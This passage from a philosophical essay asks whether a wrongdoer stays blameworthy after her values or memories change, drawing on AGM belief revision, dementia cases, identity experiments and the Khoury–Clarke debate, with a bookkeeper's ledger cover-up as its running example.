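Mara now shows him a bank statement with two payments on it, so he has to revise by ¬O. The identity requires him to contract by O first. L and the conditional together imply O, so he must also give up at least one of them. In the AGM construction, he considers the largest parts of his belief set that don't imply O. One drops the conditional and the other drops L. He selects the better option or, if he can't choose, keeps only what the two have in common.

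Gärdenfors proposed that such choices should follow "epistemic entrenchment", a ranking of beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation. General principles usually rank above single facts because they explain more. The owner therefore keeps the conditional, which reflects how ledgers work, and gives up his trust in this ledger. He then adds ¬O, which together with the conditional implies ¬L. He now believes that the workshop did not pay only once and that the ledger is wrong. If he had found the two options equally good, he would have no view about the ledger.

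Six basic postulates govern this kind of revision:

| Postulate | Formal statement | The owner's case |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K * p = Cn(K * p) | He is committed to ¬L because it follows from what he now believes |
| Success | p ∈ K * p | He accepts ¬O |
| Inclusion | K * p ⊆ K + p | He adds nothing beyond what his old beliefs and ¬O together imply |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K * p = K + p | It would apply only if he had not already believed O |
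| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K * p | He no longer believes O |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K * p = K * q | Rewording Mara's news in an equivalent way makes no difference |

Suppose that Mara never confesses, and someone instead secretly attaches a device to the owner's brain that reads his beliefs. Whenever its operator types in a sentence, the device calculates the revised set of beliefs and writes it into his brain. When the operator types ¬O, the owner ends up with exactly the beliefs he would have had after seeing the bank statement. The device would satisfy all six postulates for any sentence the operator chose, even though the owner would have had no evidence and done no thinking. The postulates restrict only how the old beliefs, the new sentence and the resulting beliefs are related, so they can't distinguish a change caused by a confession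 from one caused by the device.

Critics dispute Success, the requirement that revision always accept the new information, because a sensible person may find some claims so implausible that nothing could make her accept them. Other models allow an agent to reject some inputs. But a device that imposes beliefs could also include a filter and impose only the beliefs that passed.

The model also keeps no record of where beliefs came from. Suppose someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, learns that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source then tells him that she had a child. Recovery, a much-debated AGM postulate for contraction, requires him to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter. This is because his belief set still contains "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son and a daughter" after the contraction, even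 though his only ground for that was the novel. For AGM this is a technical problem with one postulate, but it matters more for answerability, because a person asked why she believes something has to say where she got the belief.

### When a disease changes someone's mind

Values raise the same problem, and dementia provides some of the clearest cases. Franklin-Hall (2024) asks in *Remaining True to Ourselves* whether something a person used to value can still affect what is good for him after he stops caring about it. Mr. Amato, who has Alzheimer's disease, lives fairly contentedly in a care home. He walks around the common areas half-dressed and doesn't mind, but his children know that he used to consider privacy and propriety part of a dignified life. Ms. Bell, who also has dementia, is giving away heirlooms that she once very much wanted to keep in the family. She enjoys it, and when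 her daughter reminds her what they meant to her, she tends to joke and change the subject.

Franklin-Hall thinks others should usually go by a person's present values, because people make up their minds over time, starting from what they thought before. Later values aren't always wiser, since judgment can get worse, but anyone who weighed Mara's old values equally with her new ones would still be ignoring her decision to reject the old ones.

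That reason no longer applies if the person has lost the ability to understand and appreciate why he held the old value. On Franklin-Hall's Revision Model, he has not revised that value, which still counts as his last authoritative view of the matter. So it may still be good for Mr. Amato that the staff keep him clothed. The test applies to one value at a time, whereas Ronald Dworkin and Agnieszka Jaworska give authority to either the past or the present outlook as a whole. If Ms. Bell can no longer grasp why the heirlooms mattered, her old attachment to them counts, but so does her present pleasure in giving.

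This ability is partly emotional. Mr. Amato might still know what privacy is but be unable to feel his former concern for it. The ability doesn't require memory, however. Franklin-Hall imagines someone who forgets everything before an accident but is otherwise unimpaired. This person isn't responsible for the initial change in her values, but she is answerable for the values she adopts from then on, because she can reexamine the reasons behind the old ones. People can also be answerable for changes they didn't decide to make. Someone who was busy with other things and let his ideals fade is answerable for that if he could have reflected on them as they faded.

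This complicates the case of the injured Mara. If she still understands why a spotless record once mattered to her, she can compare it with honesty and decide which she prefers. If she stands by honesty, she can answer for it from then on, even though she didn't come to it by thinking. If the injury left her unable to see why anyone would care about a reputation, she would not have revised her old value, and Mr. Amato may not have revised his either.

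Franklin-Hall writes about well-being and sets aside what people ought to do all things considered. Extending his model to responsibility needs a separate argument, because an unrevised value has different consequences there. Mr. Amato's old concern for privacy gives other people a reason to do something for him. But suppose he had also spent years cheating a business partner out of spite, and dementia then removed both the spite and his ability to understand it. If the model applied directly to responsibility, the spite would still be his last authoritative view, only because he became too ill to give it up. That seems a bad reason to keep blaming him.

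A narrower part of Franklin-Hall's model does apply to responsibility. He describes answerability for a change of values as a kind of responsibility. He also claims that a person hasn't changed her mind if she can no longer understand what she used to think, and this claim doesn't depend on any theory of well-being. The claim helps identify which changes an agent can answer for, but it doesn't settle whether she is still to blame for what she did before the change.

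### What remains of the old character

Ramsoomair (2021) writes about responsibility directly in *Answering for the past*, starting with the case of Stanley "Tookie" Williams, a founding member of the Crips street gang. California executed him in December 2005 for murders he was convicted of committing in 1979. On death row he had renounced the gang and written children's books against gang violence. When he died, supporters shouted that the state had killed an innocent man, meaning that he was no longer the man who had committed the murders.

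Ramsoomair builds on the philosopher Angela Smith's account of answerability, on which people can be asked to justify whatever depends on their evaluative judgments. It makes sense to ask a man why he forgot his partner's birthday, since he would probably have remembered if he had cared more, but not to ask him to justify being tall. Ramsoomair adds that an answer about the past must draw on reasons the agent still holds. Otherwise it explains what happened but is not a personal answer.

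Ramsoomair then distinguishes altering an evaluative character from replacing it. In her sense, a character is replaced when its old values are gone and others have taken their place, however that came about. (The injured Mara's change was a replacement in a different sense, because it bypassed her reasons.) Ramsoomair compares character to soup. Tomato soup with extra basil is still tomato soup, but a cook who keeps swapping ingredients will eventually have a different soup.

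Ramsoomair's main examples are versions of Alex, the violent teenager in *A Clockwork Orange*. In the film, a treatment makes violence nauseating to him but leaves his taste for it intact, so he remains answerable for his crimes. At the end of the novel, he is growing bored with violence and starting to want a family, but he still has some of his old desires, so he is answerable there too. Ramsoomair also imagines an Alex whose brainwashers wipe out all his values and install new ones. He is no longer answerable for what he did before. But if they had installed the same cruel values again, she is inclined to think he would be. Philosophers writing about manipulation have long disagreed about whether such a history should matter more.

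Most people change less neatly, so Ramsoomair needs a threshold. She adapts one from Delia Graff's work on vague words such as "bald". Two scoops of coffee that differ by a few grains can still count as the same for making coffee. Likewise, a wrongdoer remains answerable if she is "saliently similar" to her earlier self, meaning similar enough for the purpose at hand in the respects that matter to the act. If three values lay behind a crime, keeping two of them might be enough for her to remain answerable, and a change in her musical taste would be irrelevant.

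By this test Williams probably remained answerable. He was ashamed of his past but still refused to inform on former gang members. Ramsoomair argues that shame and inner conflict show that old values are still present. She doesn't conclude that this justified executing him. She thinks he might well have stopped being answerable if he had lived.

The threshold is less clear for people than for coffee, where everyone knows the purpose. The owner Mara works for may want to know whether he can trust her with the books again, while her colleague wants to understand why she stayed silent for three months. They could reasonably use different thresholds, and she would then be answerable to one of them and not the other. Ramsoomair accepts that no single threshold fits every case. But she also writes that it must be reasonable to expect the agent to approach the world as before, which makes the test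 look like a forecast of reoffending, even though she warns against confusing the two.

### Changing by reasonable steps

A long life can change someone as thoroughly as brainwashing does. Suppose Mara has twenty values at the time of the cover-up, and each year she replaces one of the originals with a new one, always after careful thought and for a reason she can state. She keeps nineteen of her twenty values from one year to the next, but after twenty years none of the originals is left.

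The AGM postulates allow the same to happen with beliefs. Every revision in a series can satisfy them, and the series can end in a belief set that shares only logical truths with the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, how to model repeated changes is a much-discussed problem.

On Franklin-Hall's model, each of Mara's exchanges is a revision because she understood the value she was giving up. It is less clear that she can answer for the whole series of exchanges. By the end, she might find her first values as hard to appreciate as a child finds the concerns of adults. Like the memories of Reid's old general, her understanding could hold between neighboring stages but fail between the first and the last. Franklin-Hall's remarks on fading ideals suggest that she need only have understood each value while giving it up. A stricter test would require her to understand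 the original values now, but most healthy people could probably pass that too. Franklin-Hall's example is Don, who once wanted to stay a bachelor all his life and is now a contented husband and father. Don finds his old outlook alien but can still see what appealed to him about it.

Ramsoomair's test compares only an agent's values at the time of the act with her values later. Suppose three of Mara's twenty values lay behind the cover-up, and she stays answerable while she keeps at least two of them. If she gives up one of the three in year 4 and another in year 9, she stops being answerable in year 9, when she still has eleven of her original values. If the three are the last to go, she is still answerable after eighteen years, when she has only two original values left. So which parts of her character have changed matters more than how much of it has changed. That is sensible, but the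 test also implies that by year 20 she is no longer answerable for the cover-up on either schedule, however good her reasons for giving up those values were.

That last result is hard to accept. The chameleon escapes his commitments all at once, and it would be strange if Mara could escape her colleague's question by giving hers up slowly and thoughtfully. Ramsoomair would say that Mara can now only explain the cover-up, since she no longer holds the reasons behind it. But she can also say why she came to think those reasons bad, and she would be relying on values she holds today to do so. That seems personal enough to count as an answer. The brainwashed Alex can give no such account of how his values changed.

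Mara's answer depends on her retracing the steps, which few people could do after twenty years. If she remembers only where she started and where she ended up, she may need diaries or old friends to supply the steps in between. Her reasons may also look better to her now than they once would have, because each change affected the standards by which she judged the next. Someone who became cruel by equally well-considered steps would have to answer for those steps too.

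## What evaluative orientation is and how much of it must last

The example of Mara's twenty values treated a value as something a person either has or lacks. Philosophers disagree about what kind of mental state a value is, and about which of a person's wishes and feelings belong to the standpoint she acts from. During the three months her colleague was under suspicion, Mara wanted to look infallible, felt sorry for him, and on some evenings wanted to stop thinking about it. A theory of evaluative orientation has to explain which of these motives, if any, made her silence her own in the sense that matters for responsibility.

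### Four accounts of where an agent stands

In *Free Agency* (1975), the philosopher Gary Watson distinguished what a person values from what merely moves her. Her valuational system consists of the considerations that, together with her factual beliefs, lead her to judge what is best to do. Her motivational system consists of whatever gets her to act. Watson imagined a squash player who is losing badly and feels an urge to hit his opponent in the face with the racket, but sees nothing good in doing so. On Watson's account, people act freely when what moves them is also what they judge best.

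This fits Mara if she thought, as she altered the ledger, that her reputation was worth a lie. But suppose she believed she ought to be honest, and lied because she couldn't face the owner. Her motive then went against her values, so the lie seems not to have been fully hers. Her colleague would find that excuse far too convenient. Watson later conceded that his account was too rationalistic, since people sometimes wholeheartedly do things that they don't judge best.

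Harry Frankfurt gave more weight to the will. Golden's *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* discusses lectures that Frankfurt published in 2006. Frankfurt held that people can step back from their impulses and accept or reject them, and that a motive they willingly accept becomes their own. In his view, to care about something is to want it and to want to go on wanting it. A person who cares feels that neglecting the desire is a lapse, and she tries to renew it if it fades. Caring therefore connects her present self to her later self. On this account, Mara could care about looking infallible without judging it best.

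Frankfurt's ideal is wholeheartedness, in which people's motives don't conflict with their attitudes toward those motives. Suppose Mara half wanted to confess and half wanted to be rid of that wish. Golden objects that Frankfurt's ideal turns such ambivalence into a defect. He prefers an ideal of humility, on which people learn and grow partly by losing commitments or having others unsettle them. The objection also matters for responsibility, since it would be odd if Mara's mixed feelings made her three months of silence any less hers. Those feelings may even have led her to confess.

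Angela Smith's account, which Ramsoomair builds on, requires only that an attitude or omission depend on the person's evaluative judgments, which needn't be conscious. It doesn't require endorsement or a united will. Mara's silence reflected a judgment that her reputation counted for more than her colleague's good name, whatever she told herself. The silence was hers because others could ask her to defend that judgment. Feelings that don't respond to judgment are harder for Smith to explain. A man may know that pigeons are harmless and still be terrified of them. Smith could reply that part of him judges them dangerous, but if the fear is the only sign of that judgment, the judgment explains very little.

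In *Self-Expression*, Chandra Sripada (2016) bases the standpoint on cares, which he understands as lasting clusters of dispositions. Someone who cares about a garden tends it for its own sake, wants to go on caring about it, thinks it worthwhile, and is happy or upset depending on how it does. An action expresses her self if one of her cares motivates it. Sripada allows cares to conflict, so Mara's silence and her confession could both express her self.

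His account handles indifference less well. Suppose Mara forgets to pass on a phone message from her colleague's sick father. Her lapse need not have come from anything she cares about, and her colleague's complaint is that she didn't care. Smith can handle this case more easily, because forgetting can reflect a judgment that the message didn't matter much.

For Watson and Smith, a view about reasons would have to last, whereas for Frankfurt and Sripada, something closer to an attachment would. In healthy adults the two usually go together, but in dementia an attachment can outlast the ability to explain it.

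### How rich the standpoint has to be

Franklin-Hall compares three proposals about how much of an outlook a person needs for her present view to determine what is good for her. Ronald Dworkin's is the most demanding. He distinguished experiential interests, such as having pleasant experiences, from critical interests, such as achievements and close relationships, which people take to make their lives genuinely better. He thought nothing could improve a life in this second way unless the person endorsed it at some level. But he also required her to have a sense of her life as a whole. Once she loses that, he thought, others should consult the convictions she used to hold.

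Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that valuing is enough. To value something, a person must be able to give some account of what makes it worthwhile, and recognize that better reasons could in principle change her mind. The person doesn't need a view of her whole life. In later work, Jaworska lowered the threshold to caring, which she understands as a strong, lasting and coherent pattern of emotion and attention that presents something as important. Caring doesn't require judgments about what is good, or feelings such as pride and shame.

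Suppose a retired teacher always insisted on paying her own way. Now that she has mid-stage Alzheimer's disease, she lets her neighbors buy her lunch because she thinks it makes them feel useful. She can no longer say what sort of life she wants overall, so for Dworkin her old insistence still counts. On Jaworska's 1999 account, her present view has authority because she can explain what is good about the lunches and would reconsider if a neighbor were short of money.

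A year later, the teacher can't explain any of this, but she still watches for the neighbors every day, worries when they are late and is delighted when they arrive. Others should now return to her former views if the threshold is valuing, but should still follow her present ones if it is caring. Jaworska thinks many people with mid-stage Alzheimer's can still value things, so Dworkin's threshold makes the biggest difference for them.

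Franklin-Hall finds it puzzling that former values should matter only once the present outlook has become too poor. He also wonders whether caring is too strong a requirement, since a person might benefit from something good just by appreciating it in the moment.

Responsibility needs its own threshold. Answerability fits Jaworska's idea of valuing quite closely, because answering for something means offering a reason and accepting that it could be a bad one. A person who can only care may still act in ways that show what matters to her, and on Sripada's account those actions are hers, but there would be little point in demanding that she justify them. Dworkin's threshold seems too high for responsibility. Plenty of healthy people have never formed a view of their life as a whole, and the owner could still ask any of them why they altered his ledger. The more local values attached to what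 Korsgaard calls practical identities, such as being a bookkeeper or a friend, would be enough.

### The capacity to value without the memories

All three thresholds concern a capacity that a person can keep while her particular values change. The injured Mara has new values, but she can still weigh reasons and explain what she now thinks worthwhile. The much worse injury would have left her with the mind of a two-year-old and destroyed most of that capacity.

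However, the capacity to value can't tie Mara to her past, because her colleague has it too and he didn't alter the ledger. It helps make her someone who can answer now, but something else has to explain why she should answer for that particular lie. That could be her old values, or it could be the history that connects her to the lie.

Studies of amnesia suggest that the capacity depends less on personal memories than one might expect. After a motorcycle accident in 1981, a Canadian man known as K.C. could not remember a single event from his life or imagine his own future. In *Future Decision-Making Without Episodic Mental Time Travel*, Kwan, Craver and colleagues (2012) gave him choices between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. K.C. discounted the later rewards at about the same rate as healthy people, and just as consistently. So he still treated the future as worth something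 and could choose sensibly, but he couldn't give a rationale for preferring a larger reward later, which matters for answerability.

Craver, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2016), in *Moral Judgment in Episodic Amnesia*, gave moral dilemmas to people with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for personal memory. The patients still made moral judgments, and vividly picturing themselves in the situation influenced their answers, as it does in healthy people. But in the same year McCormick and colleagues reported that patients with similar damage were more likely than healthy people to reject harming one person to save several.

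Such patients are rare, so the samples are very small. The dilemmas also tested whether the patients could make judgments, not whether they had kept the values they held before the damage. The results make it plausible that the amnesiac Mara could lose much of her past and still value things, but they don't show that everyone with amnesia keeps their earlier values.

### Which changes make someone seem different

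Psychologists have also asked which changes make people feel that someone else is no longer the same person. In the first of five online experiments in *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) told 148 Americans about Jim, who needs a partial brain transplant after a car accident. In one version, the surgery left Jim unchanged. In each of the others, he lost only his ability to recognize objects, his memories of his life, his desires, or his moral conscience. Participants rated their agreement that the patient was still Jim from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 when nothing had changed, 2.7 when he couldn't recognize objects, 3.7 when he lost either his memories or his desires, and 4.8 when he lost his conscience.

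Three of the other experiments gave similar results:

| Scenario | Participants | What they rated | Moral traits | Memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pill removes one trait | 209 | How much the person changes, from 0 to 100% | 60.7 | 39.2 |
| A soul moves to another body | 318 | Whether the trait goes with it, from 1 to 7 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| An old friend has changed over 40 years | 79 | How far his true self has altered, from 0 to 100% | 62.3 | About 36 |

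The difference between moral traits and memories was about 1.15 standard deviations for the pill, which is large, and about 0.45 for the soul. The standard deviation here measures how much that difference varied between participants. In the remaining experiment, 118 people chose which of two traits was more likely to survive reincarnation. They picked each of the ten moral traits more often than any of the ten personality traits.

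Some memories mattered a great deal. Participants thought that a pill that removed traumatic memories would change a person by 65.5%, and one that removed memories of commuting to work by 21.7%. They put the change at 69% for losing the ability to recognize loved ones and 19% for celebrities. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that memories matter to identity largely because they are connected to people's social and moral lives.

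These experiments mix losing the capacity to value with changing what one values. After the transplant, Jim can no longer tell right from wrong, so he has lost part of that capacity. The old friend who has become a racist still has it, but he values different things. People treat both as deep changes, but only Jim's would make it unfair to ask him for moral reasons.

In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) recruited 248 relatives of real patients, mostly spouses, through online support groups for three diseases. Seventy-six patients had frontotemporal dementia, which often damages empathy and social restraint, 114 had Alzheimer's disease, and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement. The relatives rated the patient's symptoms and changes in 64 traits, and answered four questions about identity, such as whether the patient ever seemed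 like a stranger. The researchers analyzed the 15 traits most closely related to morality and the 15 least related.

Relatives reported more loss of identity in frontotemporal dementia than in ALS (by 1.54 standard deviations) or Alzheimer's (by 0.45). The diseases did not differ significantly in how much they impaired daily life, so overall severity doesn't explain the result.

The researchers then estimated how strongly each kind of change predicted the loss of identity, holding the others constant. A one-standard-deviation increase in moral change went with a 0.73 increase in perceived identity change. The figure was 0.15 for language problems and close to zero for amnesia.

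Among Alzheimer's patients alone, moral change was again the only significant predictor, with an estimate of 0.56 in the article's text and 0.52 in its table. The estimate for amnesia was 0.28, but with only 114 patients it was too uncertain to be significant. The evidence that memory loss has no effect is therefore weaker for Alzheimer's patients than for the whole group. For each patient, the same relative provided both sets of ratings at one time. A woman who feels that her husband has become a stranger might therefore rate him as less loyal or kind than he is.

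Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017), in *The Role of Moral Beliefs, Memories, and Preferences in Representations of Identity*, compared widely shared moral beliefs, such as those about murder, with controversial ones, such as those about abortion, with memories, and with preferences such as a favorite color. In the first study, with 103 participants, changes to widely shared beliefs seemed to matter more to identity than changes to controversial beliefs or preferences, but not significantly more than changes to memories. In the second, with 266 participants, changes to widely shared beliefs scored higher than changes to memories, 49 to 40 on a 100-point scale.

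The third study, with 115 participants, looked for an explanation. People thought they would change by 50 points if their widely shared beliefs changed and by 32 if their controversial ones did, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. Their estimates of how much each change would affect their relationships in the community statistically accounted for roughly half the gap. So part of what people call a change of identity may be the prospect of losing their place among others. Mara's colleague might well feel that he no longer knows her, but that feeling would reflect their relationship as well as Mara herself.

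### Better, worse and the same man

The direction of a change also affects these judgments. Phineas Gage was an American railroad worker who survived an iron rod through his brain in 1848. By the usual account he became much crueler, and friends reported that he was "no longer Gage". Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, gave 140 people one of two versions of the story, in which either a kind man becomes cruel or a cruel man becomes kind. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (he was still the same person) to 7 (the original man had ceased to exist). The average was 3.26 when the man became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind, a gap of 0.36 standard deviations.

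Tobia found a similar gap, of 0.40, when he gave another 140 people either Parfit's Russian case or a version in which a young man who opposes socialism later comes to support it. In both experiments, all the averages were below the midpoint of 4, so people leaned on average toward saying that it was still the same person, even after a change for the worse.

His second experiment is less informative about promises than it looks. Participants chose between a character who thought the husband was the same man and could release his wife, and one who thought he was a different man and could not. They had no option to say that he was the same man and she was still bound, so their answers can't show which judgment came first.

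Starmans and Bloom (2018), in *Nothing Personal*, objected more generally that many such experiments fail to separate similarity from personal identity, so people who call someone "a different person" may only mean that he has changed a lot.

De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity*, replied that likeness can't explain why people judge getting better and getting worse differently, because the amount of change is the same. They argue that people believe everyone has a morally good true self, so someone who improves seems to have found himself, while someone who turns cruel seems to be gone. They take the remarks of Gage's family fairly literally, but they distinguish personal identity from legal identity, which doesn't change when someone turns cruel.

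In their rejoinder *If You Become Evil, Do You Die?*, Starmans and Bloom accepted the explanation about the true self but denied that it bears on survival. Kindness could be the most important thing about a man named Bob, they argued, and he could still exist after losing it. Similarly, a person who says "I'm not myself today" doesn't mean it literally. They also argued that legal identity partly follows ordinary ideas about persons. If surgeons put Fred's brain into Bob's donated body, people would give the patient a new legal identity, but they don't give someone a new one for becoming immoral.

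In *One—But Not the Same*, Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues tested the objection by repeating Tobia's experiment and adding plainer questions. Among the 268 people in the final analysis, the effect of direction appeared again, at 0.39 standard deviations. But when asked how many people the story described, not counting the doctors and the two characters arguing about it, 93% answered "one" when Phineas improved and 92% when he got worse. Participants also strongly agreed that the man after the accident had originally had the opposite character.

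This result favors Starmans and Bloom, at least for the Gage story. The researchers excluded 33 people who counted three or more, but including them did not change the main findings. De Freitas and colleagues could still say that people have some further notion of a person's essence in mind, but on that notion a man can lose his essence and still be the man who had it before.

These studies therefore give little support to the argument that a changed wrongdoer is literally somebody else and so can't be responsible. They show which changes people find deepest, and those may well be the changes that most affect trust and affection. That could help explain why the owner would find it harder to work with a cruel Mara than with a forgetful one, but it doesn't settle whether she still owes him money.

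If Mara's debt depended on whether she seemed like the same person, she would have a better chance of escaping it by becoming cruel than by becoming kind. Judgments of identity also vary with who makes them. *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that people who score higher on a measure of psychopathic traits give moral changes less special weight, or none, in these judgments. It would be absurd for Mara's debt to depend on the personality of whoever was considering it.

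The pattern also fits poorly with the most familiar plea for reformed offenders. Stanley Williams's supporters claimed that he was no longer the man who had committed the murders, yet he had changed for the better, and people in Tobia's experiments were more willing to call someone the same person after such a change. His supporters may have been using the language of identity to express a view about what he deserved. In the Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium* on Tobia's work, Jennifer Rowe suggested that people might also be readier to see Gage as the same man if he consciously embraced his new character. But that would be a judgment about who he is. To learn whether people still blame him, researchers have to ask about blame or punishment directly, as some have done in studies of punishment after long delays.

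## Whether blame lasts when the wrongdoer's values have changed

All three Maras are very probably the same person who altered the ledger. If being the same person is enough to keep someone blameworthy, what they now value or remember doesn't matter, and her colleague's resentment is as fitting toward each of them as it was on the day she confessed. Khoury and Matheson deny that being the same person is enough.

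Khoury and Matheson accept that blame is permanent in one sense, because it will always be true that Mara was blameworthy on the day of the cover-up. But they think people can stop being blameworthy, much as a swimmer can stop being fast. It will always be true that she was fast at twenty, even if she is slow at eighty.

### The argument from continuity

Their target is the claim that a wrongdoer stays exactly as blameworthy as she was for as long as she is the same person. The argument against it has six steps:

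1. On the leading theories, being the same person over time requires only continuity, either of a living body or of a mind.
2. Both kinds of continuity can hold between two stages of a life that share no distinctive trait. (A distinctive trait is one that varies from person to person, like Mara's wish to look infallible. The belief that two and two make four is not distinctive.)
3. So a wrongdoer can remain the same person after losing every distinctive trait that led to the wrong.
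4. If identity were enough for lasting blameworthiness, she would then be as blameworthy as ever, whatever she had become.
5. But whether blame fits someone now must depend in some way on what she is like now.
6. So identity is not enough.

Most of the dispute is about step 5, which Khoury and Matheson support with two cases. In one, Brian does something blameworthy and then suffers severe brain damage in a car accident. He is continuous with his earlier self in body and mind, but they don't count him as blameworthy because, like Mara with the mind of a two-year-old, he is no longer a moral agent. His case gives no reason to excuse the three Maras, who are all still moral agents.

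Leon's case goes further. At thirty he is a ruthless conquistador who finds an island where people often live past 500, perhaps because of the water in an ancient well. He drinks from the well and massacres the island's native inhabitants. Over the next five centuries his character changes as gradually as anyone's does. At 530 he is a moral saint, with no memory of the massacre and none of the beliefs, desires or intentions that led to it. Khoury and Matheson conclude that he is still the same person but is no longer blameworthy for the massacre.

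They don't think this frees him from every response to the massacre. A victim could reasonably blame him, given the evidence, and still be mistaken. He might have reason to acknowledge the harm and express regret, and his guilt could be admirable even if irrational. He may also owe the victims compensation if he benefited from the killings.

A critic might reply that the saint is not the same person as the conquistador, so we can learn nothing about identity from the case. But suppose Leon loses one psychological connection at a time. If his identity ended at a definite moment, the loss of a single connection would replace a fully blameworthy man with a blameless one. If it faded gradually, it would not be numerical identity as philosophers usually understand it, which doesn't come in degrees.

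### How much blame is left

Khoury and Matheson propose that later blameworthiness is a function of relevant psychological connectedness rather than identity. A person remains as blameworthy as she was at the time of the act if all the relevant connections hold, and is not blameworthy if none do.

Invented figures can illustrate how much depends on the function. Suppose someone's blameworthiness was 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 when she acted, and her relevant connectedness to that time is now 0.5.

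- Under a linear function, her blameworthiness is now 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.
- Under a threshold function, she keeps all of it while connectedness is at or above some cut-off, and none of it below. With a cut-off of 0.4 her blameworthiness is still 0.8, and with a cut-off of 0.6 it is zero.

Khoury and Matheson choose neither function. They say that blameworthiness decreases as relevant connectedness decreases, which counts against a simple threshold like the one Ramsoomair uses for answerability. But many other functions would fit that claim. For instance, if blameworthiness were proportional to the square of connectedness, the result would be 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2.

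They also leave open which connections are relevant. In *Forgiveness, Repentance, and Diachronic Blameworthiness*, Khoury answers that the criticizable states expressed in the act must persist. He mentions that someone could instead require only a single memory of the act, but he doesn't adopt this view.

On Khoury's answer, the amnesiac Mara is still fully blameworthy. Her wish to look infallible lay behind the cover-up, and she still has it, so it makes no difference that she can't remember the ledger. The reformed Mara is less blameworthy, or not blameworthy at all if nothing of the old attitude remains. The same is true of the injured Mara, who has exactly the same values. Khoury's test concerns which states have persisted and not how the others disappeared. (In *Synchronic and diachronic responsibility*, he used the same idea to explain why manipulated agents seem not to be responsible.)

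If a single memory of the act were enough for someone to remain blameworthy, the reformed Mara and the injured Mara would both still be blameworthy, since both remember what they did. That would be an odd result for the reformed Mara, who might be deliberately remembering the act so that she never does it again.

One worry about Khoury's view is that it lets people off too easily, because a fickle person might do wrong on Monday and by Tuesday have lost the attitudes that led to it. Khoury replies that the relevant attitudes are deep ones, such as values and concerns, which are tied to many of a person's other beliefs, feelings and habits. To lose them, a person would have to change a great deal else, which is usually slow and often painful.

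This reply is reasonable for ordinary life, but the injured Mara lost her old values in a moment. In *Still Guilty*, Randolph Clarke imagines a worse case, in which a serial rapist takes a pill that he foresees will turn him into a serial murderer thoroughly committed to respecting other people's wishes about sex. Khoury and Matheson's view seems to imply that he escapes responsibility for the rapes. They could answer that contempt for other people lies behind both the rapes and the murders, so a relevant attitude persists. But a more thorough pill could remove the contempt as well, and it still seems wrong that he could escape blame by taking it.

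### What repentance does

Khoury uses his view to solve a puzzle about forgiveness. Forgiving someone makes sense only if they are blameworthy, since otherwise there is nothing to forgive. But blame is the fitting response to a blameworthy person, so it seems a mistake to give it up. Forgiveness therefore never seems fitting.

Khoury's solution is that forgiveness requires the person to have been blameworthy, while blame is fitting only if she is blameworthy now. Someone who repents can meet the first condition without fully meeting the second, because genuine repentance consists in breaking the connections that made her blameworthy. Khoury thinks resentment represents its target as having certain defective attitudes. If the reformed Mara has lost those attitudes and her colleague knows it, his resentment misrepresents her, and it would be irrational for him to keep resenting her. This makes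 forgiveness less of a gift than many people suppose, though Khoury allows that people may also choose to forgive someone who is still blameworthy.

He accepts that nothing is unforgivable in principle. If no relevant connection survives, the wrongdoer is no longer blameworthy, however terrible the act was, just as any number multiplied by zero is zero. He also thinks blame may be able to grow. If the amnesiac Mara became even more obsessed with looking infallible, and endorsed the obsession more fully, she might become more blameworthy for a cover-up she can't remember.

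Khoury holds that repentance is enough to reduce blameworthiness but isn't necessary, since other things can also break the connections. So he would probably say that the injured Mara's colleague can fittingly forgive her because of what the blow did to her values. Her colleague might reasonably find this strange. He might feel less angry with her, or even sorry for her, but she has not yet rejected what she did to him. She can still repent if she now thinks about the three months of suspicion and condemns her own silence, though the hardest part, the change in her values, came from the blow.

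### The case for permanent blame

Clarke thinks that once someone is blameworthy for an act, she is blameworthy for it forever. A person who has served her sentence or received a pardon may owe society nothing more, but she is still guilty of the crime. He thinks moral guilt is permanent in the same way. Anyone guilty of an offense is to blame for it, which means she is worthy of blame, so some possible instance of blame will always fit her.

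Clarke takes blame to be an attitude of holding something against someone, which can be calm and can lie dormant for years. He doesn't mean that people should punish her forever, or even that anyone in particular should stay angry.

Clarke thinks Khoury and Matheson misread both of their cases. Only a moral agent can be blameworthy, but this might mean only that Brian had to be a moral agent when he did wrong, and he was. Clarke sees no argument for the further claim that Brian must be one now. He also thinks that having committed mass murder is a serious flaw, and that Leon still has it 500 years later. Blaming either man may be pointless or even wrong, all things considered, but that would not make him less blameworthy.

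Clarke's main evidence is that dead people can be blameworthy. If blame fitted only people who still had the attitudes behind their acts, and if death is the end of a person, no dead person would be blameworthy for anything. Khoury and Matheson accept something close to this. They say that Hitler in early 1945 is blameworthy, but that this isn't true of Hitler in 2018, because he didn't exist then. Clarke replies that people who blame Hitler today don't think he still has bad attitudes, and that they aren't mistaken to blame him.

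Clarke can also explain why blame often fades. In an example from Jules Coleman and Alexander Sarch, ten-year-old Megan loses her ball in a neighbor's flowerbed, and the neighbor berates her until she cries. He never apologizes. Thirty years later, it would be unreasonable for her to resent him as she did then. Clarke compares this to grief, which reasonably becomes less intense although the loss is as great as before. Megan's resentment can likewise fade as she changes, although her neighbor is no less to blame.

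On Clarke's view, all three Maras are as blameworthy as she was when she altered the ledger. They differ only in the reasons other people have to stop blaming them. Blaming the reformed Mara just as much after she had apologized and made amends would show a "meanness of spirit". Her colleague would have less reason to stop blaming the amnesiac Mara, who might do it again.

### What could still be held against her

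Matheson (2024), in *Blameworthiness Is Terminable*, replies with an example of a minor theft. The thief apologizes, pays compensation, and feels as guilty as she should. She changes so much that stealing is no longer an option for her, and her victim forgives her. Matheson argues that she is now less blameworthy than she was, and probably not blameworthy at all. Even a tiny reduction would refute the claim that blameworthiness cannot diminish.

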